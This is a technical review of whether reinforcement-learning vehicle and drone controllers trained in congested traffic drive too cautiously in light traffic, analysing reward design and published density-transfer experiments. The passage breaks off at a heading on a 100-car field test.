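A car in a queue can't go faster than the queue for long. At 29 km/h, a driver who closes a 20 m gap to 15 m arrives about 0.6 seconds sooner, however long the queue is. On an open road, driving at 30 m/s instead of 24 m/s saves more than 8 seconds per kilometre.

Reinforcement learning has to detect these differences amid random variation. Suppose the time to drive a kilometre has a standard deviation of 20 seconds across trips. Measuring a gain of 0.6 seconds at twice its standard error then takes about 9,000 trips with each way of driving, while a gain of 8 seconds takes about 50. A value function removes some of the variation, so real training needs fewer trips, but the smaller gain is still much harder to detect.

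The reward design can weaken the evidence further. Yan and colleagues reward a car for its speed divided by a desired speed, as long as it keeps a safe distance. The desired speed is normally the maximum, 10 m/s, but it falls to the leader's speed when the leader is close and at least one surrounding car is inside its safe distance. A car that matches a leader at 5 m/s can then earn the full reward, although the same speed on a clear road would earn half. This avoids penalizing a car for a delay it can't help, but the policy doesn't learn from those moments that 10 m/s is better than 5.

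Weak evidence that driving faster is better does not by itself make a policy cautious. If speed had no effect on the return, training would leave the policy's choice of speed to chance. The policy becomes cautious only when something else favours caution, such as a penalty for hard acceleration or for collisions, whose effects are easier to detect in a queue. Where the reward counts the speed of all traffic, as in the ring experiment, the evidence may itself favour slower driving.

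More training in the same congested traffic would help show whether weak evidence is making the car too cautious. Four times as many trips would halve the random error in the estimated gain. If the car's needless hesitation at familiar speeds and gaps fades with more training, the earlier evidence was too weak. Slowing that occurs because the car cannot observe traffic density would remain, since slowing is the right response in congestion.

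### Safety weight

If the reward is fixed, a matched policy and the transferred one balance safety against progress in the same way. This premise therefore holds only if the relative weight on safety and progress changes during training.

Constrained reinforcement learning has one. Instead of choosing a cost for each collision, the engineer chooses a limit *d* on the average number of collisions, and the algorithm maximizes

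P − λ × (C − d)

where P is the average credit for progress and C the average number of collisions, as before. The multiplier λ plays the part of the collision cost. It rises while collisions exceed the limit and falls, to no less than zero, while they are below it. When training ends, the policy keeps the habits that the final weight produced.

In the braking-leader example, suppose the chance of being caught out is limited to 2%. In light traffic, a car that never slows is caught out in 1% of encounters, so λ falls to zero and the matched policy does not slow. In congestion, the rate without slowing is 20%, so λ rises until slowing becomes the better choice, at λ = 0.5/0.20 = 2.5.

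A weight of 2.5 isn't enough to cause excess caution by itself. If the car could recognize light traffic, slowing would bring a benefit of 2.5 × 0.01, or 0.025, and a loss of 0.5. The weight would have to exceed 50 before slowing was worthwhile. Some other feature of congestion would have to raise it that high, such as merges where preventing one more collision takes a great deal of time. The premise is plausible if a single weight covers every kind of conflict, but a high rate of conflicts isn't enough to support it.

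An adjustable weight doesn't reliably produce caution either. Yan and colleagues compared a method of this kind with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had a fixed reward for speed and penalties for collisions. The adjustable weight raised the share of collision-free episodes from 8.6% to 96.9% on a two-lane road, but lowered it from 97.3% to 57.1% for merging and from 62.1% to 40.0% for leaving the motorway. The merging and exit tests used the same traffic density as training, so a change in density did not cause those failures. They also warn that such methods can allow violations early in training and under distribution shift.

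To isolate the effect of the weight, an engineer could train a policy in congestion, record the final λ, and then train two new policies in light traffic, one with λ fixed at the recorded value and the other with λ adjusted as usual. Both would have full experience of light traffic, so if only the policy with the fixed weight drove slowly, the weight from congestion would be responsible.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

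A related failure occurs in imitation learning, which trains a network to copy recorded driving without a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving such a network more information can make it drive worse, because it may rely on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

Codevilla and colleagues found a clear example in the CARLA simulator. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in many recorded frames, and in nearly all of them the right action is to stay still. Their network learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating, and sometimes stayed still when it should have moved. They called this the inertia problem and counted it whenever a car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before a time-out. The share of episodes with this problem grew as they added training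 data, because most of the new data repeated the common cases.

They also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would rely less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart after stopping.

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, broke the failures down by traffic level. In unfamiliar weather, their simplest network failed through inertia in 40% of episodes on empty roads, 20% in regular traffic and 22% in dense traffic. Those figures look too high, because their table of outcomes shows time-outs of every kind in only 20%, 10% and 11% of the same episodes. In both sets of figures, the rate on empty roads is about double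 the rate in traffic. Cultrera and colleagues suggest that the movement of other cars prompts a stationary car to move again, which cannot happen on an empty road.

This resembles the predicted effect, with cars most passive where the road is clearest, but in familiar weather the rates were almost the same, at 17% on empty roads and 16% in dense traffic. The comparison also varies traffic only in testing, so it can't show that congested training made the cars passive. Some of the apparent inertia was a failure of vision. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 episodes in which their improved network got stuck at traffic lights, and in 56% of those at a green light, the network's internal representation most resembled images of red lights.

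The problem persists in recent systems. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's own speed out of their planner's inputs because, in early trials, the harm from causal confusion outweighed the benefit. Without that input, the planner that drove towards the emerging car could not detect that its own car might already have stopped. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) cites evidence that some planners barely change their plans when their camera images are badly corrupted, but react strongly to changes in their reported speed.

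Removing the misleading input may only lead the policy to rely on another one. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of learned drone flight, a network copied its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the network relied on the measured velocity instead. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) review such failures in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* and conclude that the problem remains unsolved, with most fixes specific to one case.

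The traffic-light failure only partly resembles the problem of hidden density. At a traffic light, the network fails to use information that is in the camera image, whereas a car with only local observations may have no information about density.

Reinforcement learning also lets a car correct mistakes through trial and error, which imitation alone does not. A car that stands still at a green light loses reward, and when random exploration moves it forward, the reward improves. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) found that combining imitation with reinforcement learning made a planner more adaptable than imitation alone. But this correction works only in the conditions the car encounters during training. If the simulator is always congested, no amount of exploration shows what happens when the car speeds up on an open road.

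### Which premises better training would remove

Researchers disagree about whether policies fail to restart because they mistake what causes the expert's actions or because they have too little data. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that in most reported cases the network could observe every relevant variable. In those cases, plain imitation would succeed given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert's behaviour. If the expert responds to something the network can't observe, imitation fails even with unlimited data.

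For a policy trained in congestion, solving the hidden-density problem requires both more varied training and a density reading. Adding open roads to its training would supply the missing gaps and speeds and let it learn the value of driving faster. But the added roads would not reveal the density, so a policy that can't tell light traffic from congestion would still have to respond the same way to observations that occur in both. A density reading alone wouldn't help either, because it would hardly change during training.

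Even with mixed training, a single collision limit averaged over all traffic produces a single safety weight, which congestion may largely determine. This is a fault if the engineer meant the limit to hold separately in each regime. Each regime then needs its own weight, and the policy needs a way to detect which one applies.

Suppose training finds the policy with the highest possible return in congestion. The premise that the evidence about speed is weak then fails for situations that arise in a queue, because the policy takes even a half-second gain if that raises the return. The other three premises still hold. Slowing behind every leader is the best response in congestion, a weight fitted to congestion shapes the policy, and the training return doesn't depend on what the network does at speeds it never reached.

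Better optimisation can widen the gap between a policy's performance in training and in use. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on 50 levels of a maze game and tested it on new ones. As training went on, its score on the new levels fell, ending below that of the untrained policy. Their own method avoided this decline by training four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalising them for disagreeing, which discouraged behaviour that suited only a few mazes. But if all the levels had come from one narrow type of maze, the four policies could have agreed on a habit that suited only that type.

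## What experiments that vary traffic density show

If training in congestion makes a policy too cautious, that policy should drive more slowly in light traffic than a matched policy trained in lighter traffic, without avoiding enough collisions to justify the delay. Two studies, one of cars near a motorway merge and one of drones, come close to testing this. Both trained policies at several traffic levels and then ran them in the same conditions. In both, policies trained in the densest traffic did better in most tests than those trained in lighter traffic. But the car study did not test truly light traffic, and the drone study did not reward speed.

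### Thirty policies for a congested merge

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues looked for one policy that could ease congestion at a merge in many different conditions. They trained 30 policies, one for each combination of three main-road inflows (1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 cars an hour), five shares of automated cars (10%, 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%) and two ways of placing those cars in the traffic (evenly or at random). They ran each policy 100 times, using the same 100 random seeds for every policy, and measured outflow, the number of cars leaving the road per hour, and the average speed of all the cars.

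The most robust policy was trained in traffic of 2,000 cars an hour, 30% of them automated and placed at random. It improved on all-human traffic even when only 1% of the cars in the test were automated.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the test inflow, the policy trained at 2,000 cars an hour outperformed the others on both outflow and speed, even though the policy trained at 1,650 was the one matched in inflow to the test at 1,650. The main road had a single lane, so an automated car that drove too slowly would have held up everyone behind it and lowered the average speed. Within the range of these tests, training in heavier congestion produced no sign of excess caution.

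Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high inflow gives a policy more varied experience because it can produce both tightly packed and widely spaced cars, while a lower inflow mostly produces widely spaced ones. They also attribute their other two findings to variety. Random placement gave the automated cars more varied surroundings, and policies trained with it did better even when the test cars were evenly spaced. A 30% share of automated cars let them meet each other both in clusters and far apart. These explanations are plausible, but Zhang and colleagues offer them as hypotheses.

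If they are right, the policy trained at 2,000 cars an hour also trained outside congestion. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns policies trained with almost no open road.

The tests also covered only congestion-prone inflows of 1,600 to 2,000 cars an hour, well above light traffic. At those rates, a car passes every 1.8 to 2.25 seconds on average. On a quiet road with 400 cars an hour, one would pass every 9 seconds.

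All the tests of the policies had 200 cars an hour joining the simulated road from the side. The best policy slows down when there is congestion ahead, to keep the density near the merge from rising too far. A test with no cars joining would have shown whether it also slows down when there is no congestion to prevent. When Zhang and colleagues measured traffic under that condition, density stayed below about 50 cars per kilometre and no congestion formed.

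Another weakness is that each combination of training conditions had only one policy. Running a policy 100 times averages out chance differences in the test traffic, but some of the 2,000-car policy's advantage could still come from chance differences in how well each policy learned.

### Drones trained in crowded airspace

*Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) covered a much wider range of densities. It simulated drones above a city, in airspace divided into 16 layers, each 50 feet (15 m) high. Most drones cruised within one layer at 10 m/s, in roughly the same direction as the others there, and never gave way. A learned policy controlled the drones that had to climb or descend through several layers. Coming within 50 m of another drone in the same layer counted as an intrusion.

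Groot and colleagues trained policies at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square nautical mile and tested them at densities from 25 to 300. If the drones are spread evenly over the layers, each has a square about 1.5 km across to itself at a density of 25, and about 170 m across at 2,000. They trained at 2,000, a higher density than in any test, to give the policy more practice at avoiding other drones.

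They also trained a policy at each test density and compared it with a simple rule that makes the smallest velocity change that avoids a predicted intrusion. The table shows intrusions per 1,000 climbs or descents.

| Aircraft per square nautical mile | Simple rule | Policy trained at that density |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
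| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

In the lightest traffic, the matched policy had nearly twice as many intrusions as the rule. Groot and colleagues attribute this to too little relevant experience, because a drone in nearly empty airspace seldom has anything to avoid. In the three runs they plot, training levelled off after about 20,000 climbs and descents. At the rates in the table, that many manoeuvres would include about 490 intrusions at a density of 300, but only about 100 at a density of 25.

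The policy trained at a density of 2,000 had fewer intrusions than the matched policies at nearly every density. At a density of 25, its intrusion rate was roughly half that of the policy trained at 25. It also performed better than the simple rule, except in the lightest traffic, where the two were about equal. The policies trained at 300 and 2,000 performed similarly up to a density of 150, above which the 2,000 policy did better. Groot and colleagues think this is because it had more practice with conflicts involving several drones at once.

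Crowded training also taught the policies to get into fewer conflicts, meaning situations in which an intrusion would follow if both drones kept their course and speed. The reward did not penalize conflicts, but in crowded airspace, dodging one drone often leads to a conflict with another.

This transfer may have a limit in light traffic. Groot and colleagues scored the severity of each intrusion from 0 at the 50 m boundary to 1 for a collision. The 2,000 policy's intrusions were more severe at densities of 25 and 50 than in denser traffic. The researchers suggest that such a policy may have a minimum density below which it should not be used, but they do not identify the cause. Intrusions are rare in light traffic, about one in every 380 manoeuvres for the simple rule at a density of 25, so the severity scores there describe unusual events. More severe intrusions are also a safety problem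 rather than a sign of too much caution.

### Slower flight without slower crossings

Groot and colleagues also measured how fast policies trained in dense traffic flew in light traffic, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. At every test density, the policy trained at 25 flew faster horizontally than those trained at 300 and 2,000. They write that the policies trained in denser traffic may have become more "cautious".

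The direction of this difference fits the hypothesis, but the slower horizontal flight of the policies trained in crowded airspace did not delay them. The drones' task was to reach a new altitude, and in light traffic all three policies took about the same time to do so.

The reward also had no term for speed. It deducted 0.25 points for each intrusion at each time step and was otherwise zero, so a drone with clear airspace around it scored the same at 5 m/s as at 15 m/s. Without a reward for progress, even a very slow policy cannot show excess caution as defined earlier.

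The difference in horizontal speed could also be partly due to chance. When no other drone is near, the reward doesn't favour any particular speed, and the learning algorithm adds a bonus for varied behaviour. Groot and colleagues compared only one policy for each of the three training densities. Training several at each density would show whether policies trained in crowded airspace consistently choose lower speeds.

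This reward can still favour quick crossings indirectly. In crowded airspace, each extra second a drone takes to complete a climb adds to the risk of an intrusion, while in nearly empty airspace it can wait at little risk. The policy trained at 25 seems to have learned to wait, because its crossings took longer as the test traffic became denser. Groot and colleagues suggest that loitering worked in nearly empty layers but became unsafe in crowded ones, where this policy had the most intrusions. In this experiment, the policy trained in light traffic was the one that hesitated when traffic became denser.

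An efficiency term in the reward would make the experiment a better test of caution. Groot and colleagues mention adding one for a different reason, to discourage unnecessarily large manoeuvres that cause further conflicts, and warn that it must not compromise safety. With such a term, the policies trained at densities of 25 and 2,000 would both have to learn how delay affects the reward, and extra crossing time at a density of 25 would lower it.

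Even then, drones would be only an analogy for cars, because crowded airspace did not slow the drones in this simulation. The cruising drones flew at 10 m/s at every density, without braking or queuing, and the learned policy could always choose a horizontal speed between 5 and 15 m/s. A drone trained at a density of 2,000 therefore had experience of flying fast, whereas a car trained in a traffic jam has little experience of driving fast and little evidence of what it would gain from it.

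The problem of hidden density is also milder for the drones. The policy observed up to three nearby drones and had no measure of overall density, much like a car that can detect only its neighbours. But a cruising drone behaved the same way in light and dense traffic, whereas the car ahead is much more likely to brake hard in congestion. The experiment shows that skill at avoiding others can carry over from dense to light traffic, but it leaves out most of the reasons why a car might become too cautious. Groot and colleagues call for similar experiments in other fields before anyone draws a general conclusion.

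### Driving with fewer cars than in training

More recent tests are set on roads again, and some measure travel time. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) trained groups of cars to share the road in five simulated layouts. A high-level policy chooses a manoeuvre for each car, such as speeding up, yielding or changing lanes, and a low-level policy works out the steering and acceleration, subject to a safety condition called a control barrier function.

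In simplified form, if *h* is the distance to another car beyond the required minimum, the condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

so the spare distance may shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly when it is small. With α at 0.5 per second, a car with 20 m to spare may close in at up to 10 m/s, and one with 4 m to spare at up to 2 m/s. With α at 0.1, the car with 20 m to spare may close in at only 2 m/s. A lower α therefore makes a car slow down earlier.

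Ahmad and colleagues let the low-level policy learn how strict the safety condition should be and how large the safety zone around each car should be. If training in dense traffic made the cars too cautious, the safety condition itself could therefore have become too strict. This couldn't happen with a fixed safety layer, because training doesn't change it.

The cars were trained at one traffic level on each layout, then tested with fewer and more vehicles. The table shows results from the tests with fewer vehicles. "Time" is the average episode length divided by the success rate. Standard deviations are included where reported.

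| Layout | Vehicles in training | Vehicles in lighter test | Time in training traffic | Time in lighter traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 15 | 10 | 166.2 ± 2.6 | 165.2 ± 2.2 | −0.6% |
| Intersection | 30 | 20 | 332.3 ± 36 | 318.5 ± 19 | −4.1% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 20 | 404.4 | 389.3 | −3.7% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 20 | 243.6 ± 8.3 | 227.2 ± 7.8 | −6.7% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 30 | 371.1 ± 5.8 | 371.5 ± 6.8 | +0.1% |

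Between 95% and nearly 100% of cars reached their destinations in the lighter tests, about the same as in training traffic. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that density did not affect the success rate and that travel time rises with density, as expected.

The size of the change matters more for the hypothesis. Removing a third of the vehicles from the merge saved almost no time, and removing a quarter from the tollgate saved none. A policy that kept driving as it did in congestion would produce this result, but so would any policy that other cars had not been delaying much. The second explanation seems at least possible, because adding vehicles also had little effect. With 20 vehicles instead of 15, the merge took only 2% longer, and with 45 instead of 40, the tollgate took less than 1% longer.

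At the bottleneck, the cars used the extra room. Removing five vehicles shortened the time by nearly 7%, while adding five lengthened it by less than 1%. Huang and colleagues' policies also sped up when the other vehicles were gone, but neither study included a matched policy for comparison, so it is unclear whether the cars could have gone even faster.

Ahmad and colleagues could have checked this by training a second policy with 10 vehicles at the merge. If its travel time were 140 instead of about 165, with the same success rate, then the policy trained with 15 vehicles would be wasting about 15% of its travel time. A test with only one or two vehicles would reveal more, because the lighter tests kept at least two-thirds of the training traffic.

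*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) tested four policies on a three-lane motorway, in traffic ranging from very calm to denser than any in training. One policy set the car's speed and position directly. The other three chose partly or entirely from ready-made manoeuvres, such as a lane change lasting about 5 seconds. The reward penalized inappropriate speed and short following distances, so an unnecessarily slow car would lose points.

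All four policies outperformed a rule-based driver in every traffic condition. That driver controlled its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model and its lane changes with a rule called MOBIL. De Cooman and Suykens describe it as conservative, so outperforming it in calm traffic is some evidence that the learned policies were not badly overcautious. But it is a low standard, because the rule-based driver was not trained to maximize the reward. A policy trained only in calm traffic might have done better than all four.

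It is also unclear whether the calm tests involved transfer, because De Cooman and Suykens identify only the denser conditions as new to the policies. They also trained ten policies of each type but tested only the one with the best average reward late in training. This is a sensible way to choose a policy for use, but it means the tests could not show whether any of the other nine drove needlessly slowly in calm traffic.

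Their safety rule also removes one of the main ways in which congestion could teach caution. Before each action, it checks that the car could stop behind its leader if both braked as hard as possible:

gap + v_L²/(2b) − v_F²/(2b) > minimum gap

Here v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leader and follower, and *b* is their maximum braking rate. The current gap must also exceed the minimum. If *b* is 5 m/s², a car doing 30 m/s must keep a gap of 50 m plus the minimum behind a car doing 20 m/s, but only the minimum behind a car also doing 30 m/s.

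This rule stays the same in all traffic, unlike the safety condition that Ahmad and colleagues trained. It prevented every crash during training, so the policies did not have to learn from collisions how much room to leave. They could still learn to keep long gaps because the reward penalized short ones, but they could learn less about danger from dense traffic than they would have without the rule. Good results in calm traffic are therefore weak evidence of how a policy that must learn collision avoidance for itself would perform there.

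### From light traffic to dense traffic

Moving a policy from lighter to heavier traffic causes clearer problems. Zhang and colleagues found that a policy trained at 1,650 cars an hour gave lower outflow and speeds as the inflow rose. Some decline is unavoidable when more cars use the same road, but the policy trained at 2,000 cars an hour handled heavy inflows better. In Groot and colleagues' tests, the policy trained at 25 aircraft per square nautical mile had far more intrusions in dense traffic than those trained at 300 and 2,000.

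An earlier driving study supports the same conclusion. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that assembles random road maps from parts such as curves, ramps and roundabouts. The researchers trained one policy at a fixed density of 10 vehicles per lane per kilometre and another at densities drawn from 0 to 40. They tested both at densities of up to 60.

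The policy trained at varied densities consistently outperformed the fixed-density policy, including at 50 and 60 vehicles per kilometre, which were new to both. Li and colleagues describe the fixed-density policy as overfitted to its training traffic, meaning that it had learned behaviour that worked only there. With the motorway values used earlier, the critical density is about 17 cars per kilometre in each lane, so that policy had trained in what would be free flow on a motorway. It therefore failed to generalise from light traffic to dense traffic. The varied policy had trained in both, so its success does not show how a policy trained only in dense traffic would drive on an open road.

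Their simulator would suit that experiment well, because the reward gives cars a reason to hurry. A car earns 1 point per metre travelled, plus a bonus at each step that is proportional to its speed. A faster car earns a larger bonus at each step but takes fewer steps, so over a whole trip the bonus comes to about 0.03 points per metre at any speed. The reason to hurry comes from the discount factor, which makes points earned sooner worth more. Li and colleagues list a value of 0.99 for one of their two learning methods, and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a point earned 10 seconds from now is worth only 0.37 points.

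They could therefore have trained a third policy at 40 vehicles per kilometre and compared its travel time at 10 vehicles per kilometre with the fixed-density policy's. Instead, they mainly measured the shares of trips that ended in success, a crash or a traffic violation, none of which would reveal slow driving.

Taken at face value, these studies favour training in dense traffic, and Groot and colleagues recommend training in conditions much harder than those expected in use. Their results support this advice well for avoiding collisions, apart from the warning signs at the lowest densities. They don't establish that the same training gives good travel times, because the drones had no incentive to save time and the merging cars never drove on an open road, where they could have saved it.

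The reason dense training transferred well may not apply to all dense training. If Zhang and colleagues are right, training on a busy merge worked because it exposed the policy to both packed and widely spaced cars. But on Wu and colleagues' crowded ring, a policy might never have a clear road ahead, however long it trains.

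## Cruise controllers trained only on stop-and-go traffic

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues deliberately left light traffic out of the training data for a cruise controller meant for Interstate 24 in Tennessee (*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They wanted the controller to damp stop-and-go waves and so save fuel for the cars behind it. They had recordings of real drives in all kinds of traffic but trained on only four, each containing waves. They reasoned that free-flow recordings would dilute the training because they have no waves to smooth. They report that this made training faster and that the policy still worked on recordings it had not trained on.

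The four recordings alternate between low and high speeds, so the policy experienced fast driving, but not traffic that stayed fast. A leader doing 30 m/s in recordings full of stop-and-go waves is more likely to brake soon than one doing 30 m/s in light traffic. The problem of hidden density could therefore arise here even though the policy was trained on high speeds.

### Observations and reward

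In the simulator, the lead car replays a recording. The learning car follows it, and 24 cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model follow the learning car. Each training run uses a 50-second piece of a recording, and the network outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s² once a second. Its inputs are the learning car's speed, now and over the last half-second, the lead car's speed, the gap between the two cars, and the two gap limits described below. It also receives target speeds for the learning car's current position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead.

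The target speeds come from a speed planner, a program on a central server. The planner starts from average speeds that the traffic-data company INRIX supplies for stretches of road about half a mile (0.8 km) long. It fills in values between the stretches, smooths them, and suggests a speed for each point on the road. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites delays of 3 to 5 minutes in the INRIX data, and sometimes up to 10. A wave moving backwards at 16 km/h travels 0.8 km in 3 minutes, so it may be a whole stretch further back by the time the data arrive. Because of these errors, Lichtlé and colleagues give the network the target speeds as information, not as commands.

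The reward at each step is

r = −0.06 × E − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × [gap outside limits] − 0.005 × h/v

The first term penalizes E, the average rate at which the learning car and the 24 cars behind it burn fuel, so the penalty is smaller when the policy lets those cars brake and speed up less. The second term penalizes the learning car's own acceleration, *a*. The third is a fixed penalty that applies whenever the gap, *h*, is outside the permitted range. The last term penalizes the time gap, but only when *h* is over 10 m and the car's speed, *v*, is over 1 m/s.

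No term rewards speed or an early arrival. With only the first two terms, the car could score well by stopping, because it would burn little fuel, wouldn't accelerate, and would hold up the 24 cars behind it, which would then burn little fuel too. The time-gap penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't apply to a stationary car. The flat penalty would, because a leader travelling at 30 m/s is 120 m ahead of a stopped car within 4 seconds, and the stopped car then loses 0.6 points at every step.

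Earlier versions of the controller had similar problems. In the first one that Jang and colleagues describe, the reward counted only the car's own fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars opened large gaps or crashed to avoid further penalties. Counting the whole platoon's fuel use and lengthening the runs ended the crashing and stopping, but the car then stayed at the longest gap allowed. It kept what they call reasonable gaps only after they added the planner's target speeds and a small penalty for the gap itself.

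Even with that penalty, a long gap helps more in stop-and-go waves than in free flow. At 30 m/s, keeping a gap of 180 m instead of 60 m adds a penalty of 0.02 points per step. Braking at 3 m/s² adds 0.18 points per step, so one second of it is penalized as much as nine seconds of the longer gap, before counting fuel. If hard braking would otherwise be frequent, the longer gap is worth keeping. A policy trained only in stop-and-go waves could learn to keep that gap and then also keep it in free flow, where there is little braking to avoid.

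### The rules that override the network

Two hand-written rules limit how much of this caution could reach the road. One takes over when the gap is too long and the other when it is too short. The upper limit is

h_max = max(120 m, 6 s × v)

Beyond this limit, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² whatever the network outputs, up to a top speed of 35 m/s (126 km/h). Lichtlé and colleagues write that the rule applies when the gap exceeds 120 m "or" 6 seconds, but their formula takes the larger of the two, so the gap must exceed both.

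The lower limit is a failsafe. It exaggerates the car's own speed and brakes at 3 m/s² if the car would reach its leader within 6 seconds at that exaggerated speed. With v_L for the leader's speed, the limit is

h_min = 6 s × [v × (1 + 4/30) + 1 m/s − v_L]

The learned policy controls the car only between the two limits. When both cars travel at the same speed, the limits are:

| Speed of both cars | Shortest gap | Longest gap |
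|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 14 m (1.4 s) | 120 m (12 s) |
| 20 m/s | 22 m (1.1 s) | 120 m (6 s) |
| 30 m/s | 30 m (1.0 s) | 180 m (6 s) |

This leaves room for excess caution. At 30 m/s, a simulated human driver with the parameters that Jang and colleagues give leaves about 58 m, less than a third of the longest gap, 180 m. But the upper limit also restricts the delay. A car that drops back from 58 m to 180 m arrives about 4 seconds later and then has to match its leader's average speed.

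When there is no leader, the simulator reports a very large gap, so the upper rule takes over and the car speeds up to the limit. In light traffic the rule would often apply even with a leader, since 400 cars an hour in one lane, all travelling at 30 m/s, are 270 m apart on average. The network also learns little about driving at such distances, because its output has no effect there.

### Tests on unseen recordings

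Lichtlé and colleagues tested the controller on six other recordings, each with 200 simulated cars behind the leader. With 4% of the cars controlled and no lane changes, average fuel economy rose by 4.29% on the recording that was mostly free flow and by 19.96% on the one with the most waves. Without the speed planner, the 19.96% gain fell to 16.87%.

Allowing lane changes reduced the gain on the wave-filled recording to 15.40%, and throughput was about 5% lower than when humans drove all the cars. On the mostly free-flow recording, lane changes raised the gain to 6.12%. Lichtlé and colleagues also found that a higher limit on the gap saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput.

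These figures don't show whether the learned part alone would be too cautious on an open road. The free-flow test always had a leader, and the upper rule kept the controlled cars from falling far behind it, so even a very cautious network could not have driven slowly for long. The results for that test include fuel economy but not speed or gaps. Lichtlé and colleagues also do not compare their policy with one trained on free-flow recordings.

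The missing comparison would take fairly little compute, because training took about 6 hours on 90 processors. A second policy could train on free-flow recordings with the same reward. Both policies could then follow free-flow leaders while the simulator recorded their gaps and how often each rule took over. The wave-trained policy would be too cautious if, for example, it kept gaps of 5 seconds where the other kept 2, and the extra distance lowered its total reward.

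In an earlier simulation of Interstate 210 in California, which Jang and colleagues also describe, the traffic did change between training and testing. A speed limit of 5 m/s at the end of the simulated road produced the stop-and-go waves, and the policy trained only with that limit. It observed only its own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. When the limit changed, the policy still saved about as much fuel as a hand-designed controller that had been given the new limit. However, that controller's settings went no higher than 8 m/s (29 km/h), so the comparison did not cover free-flowing traffic.

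### A second controller that slowed traffic in free flow

For a field test with 100 cars, the team built a second controller, which changes the settings of the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control. Lee and colleagues explain that a controller that commands acceleration directly has to ignore the car's own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems. Changing the settings keeps those systems working, and it was possible on more of the available cars.

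The second controller therefore chooses a set speed and one of three gap settings, which correspond to time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. It can still open a longer gap by lowering the set speed. To suit more types of car, it observes only whether there is a leader within about 80 m, not the distance to it. Its reward again penalizes fuel use, acceleration and gaps outside the limits, but replaces the time-gap penalty with one on the squared difference between the car's speed and the planner's target.

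Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4% of the cars were controlled, and compared several candidate controllers using two versions of the speed planner. The table shows the change relative to all-human traffic, first for planner A, then for planner B. For the hand-designed controller, it shows the version that saved the most fuel in stop-and-go waves, out of six.

| Controller | Fuel per mile among waves | Average speed in free flow |
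|---|---|---|
| Low-speed network | −18.5%, −23.2% | −27.5%, −34.3% |
| Learned candidate A | −13.3%, −14.3% | −22.4%, −25.2% |
| Learned candidate B | −11.6%, −12.4% | −21.5%, −23.8% |
| Learned candidate C | +0.5%, −3.2% | −0.9%, −0.9% |
| High-speed network | +1.4%, +2.8% | +0.3%, +0.4% |
| Hand-designed | −14.9%, −12.2% | −15.2%, −15.4% |

The low-speed network saved the most fuel in stop-and-go waves, but in free flow it cut the average speed from 71.9 mph to 52.1 mph with planner A and to 47.3 mph with planner B. Jang and colleagues said it had difficulty maintaining traffic speeds, so they used it only below 60 mph (97 km/h) and the high-speed network above that.

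This is the clearest case of a learned controller driving slowly on a clear road, but it doesn't establish that the training traffic was the cause. Jang and colleagues say the project's training data included both low and high speeds, so that controllers would handle the transitions between them. They do not say that the low-speed network trained only in congestion.

The hand-designed controllers also weaken the case that training causes the slowing. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) presents them as another option for the same system, in which the planner sets target speeds and each car combines them with its own observations. None of the six versions was trained on traffic, yet all of them slowed free-flow traffic by 11% to 16%. Every controller, learned or hand-designed, that cut fuel use among waves by more than 4% also slowed free-flow traffic by more than 11%,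 except the combined controller, which uses the high-speed network above 60 mph. Something these controllers share, such as the aim of saving fuel or the planner's target speeds, could account for part of the slowing.

The slow driving may even have increased the total reward. In free flow, the low-speed network used 25% less fuel per mile with planner A and 29% less with planner B. Saving fuel increases the reward, but the reward also penalizes departures from the target speed. Jang and colleagues do not give the coefficients for this version, so readers cannot calculate which effect was larger.

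The high-speed network is the closest to a matched policy, but it received different inputs. For example, it was not given target speeds for the road ahead. A fairer comparison would be to retrain the low-speed network in free flow, with the same inputs and reward as before. If it still averaged about 52 mph with planner A, the original training traffic would not be the cause.

Switching networks at 60 mph may not fix the problem for a car leaving a jam. The car starts under the low-speed network, and if that network settles near 50 mph on a clear road, the car may never reach 60 mph, where the high-speed network takes over. In the free-flow simulation, the combined controller's results are identical to those of the high-speed network. This suggests that the cars stayed above 60 mph throughout, so the simulation probably did not test the switch from the low-speed network.

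### The 100-car field test

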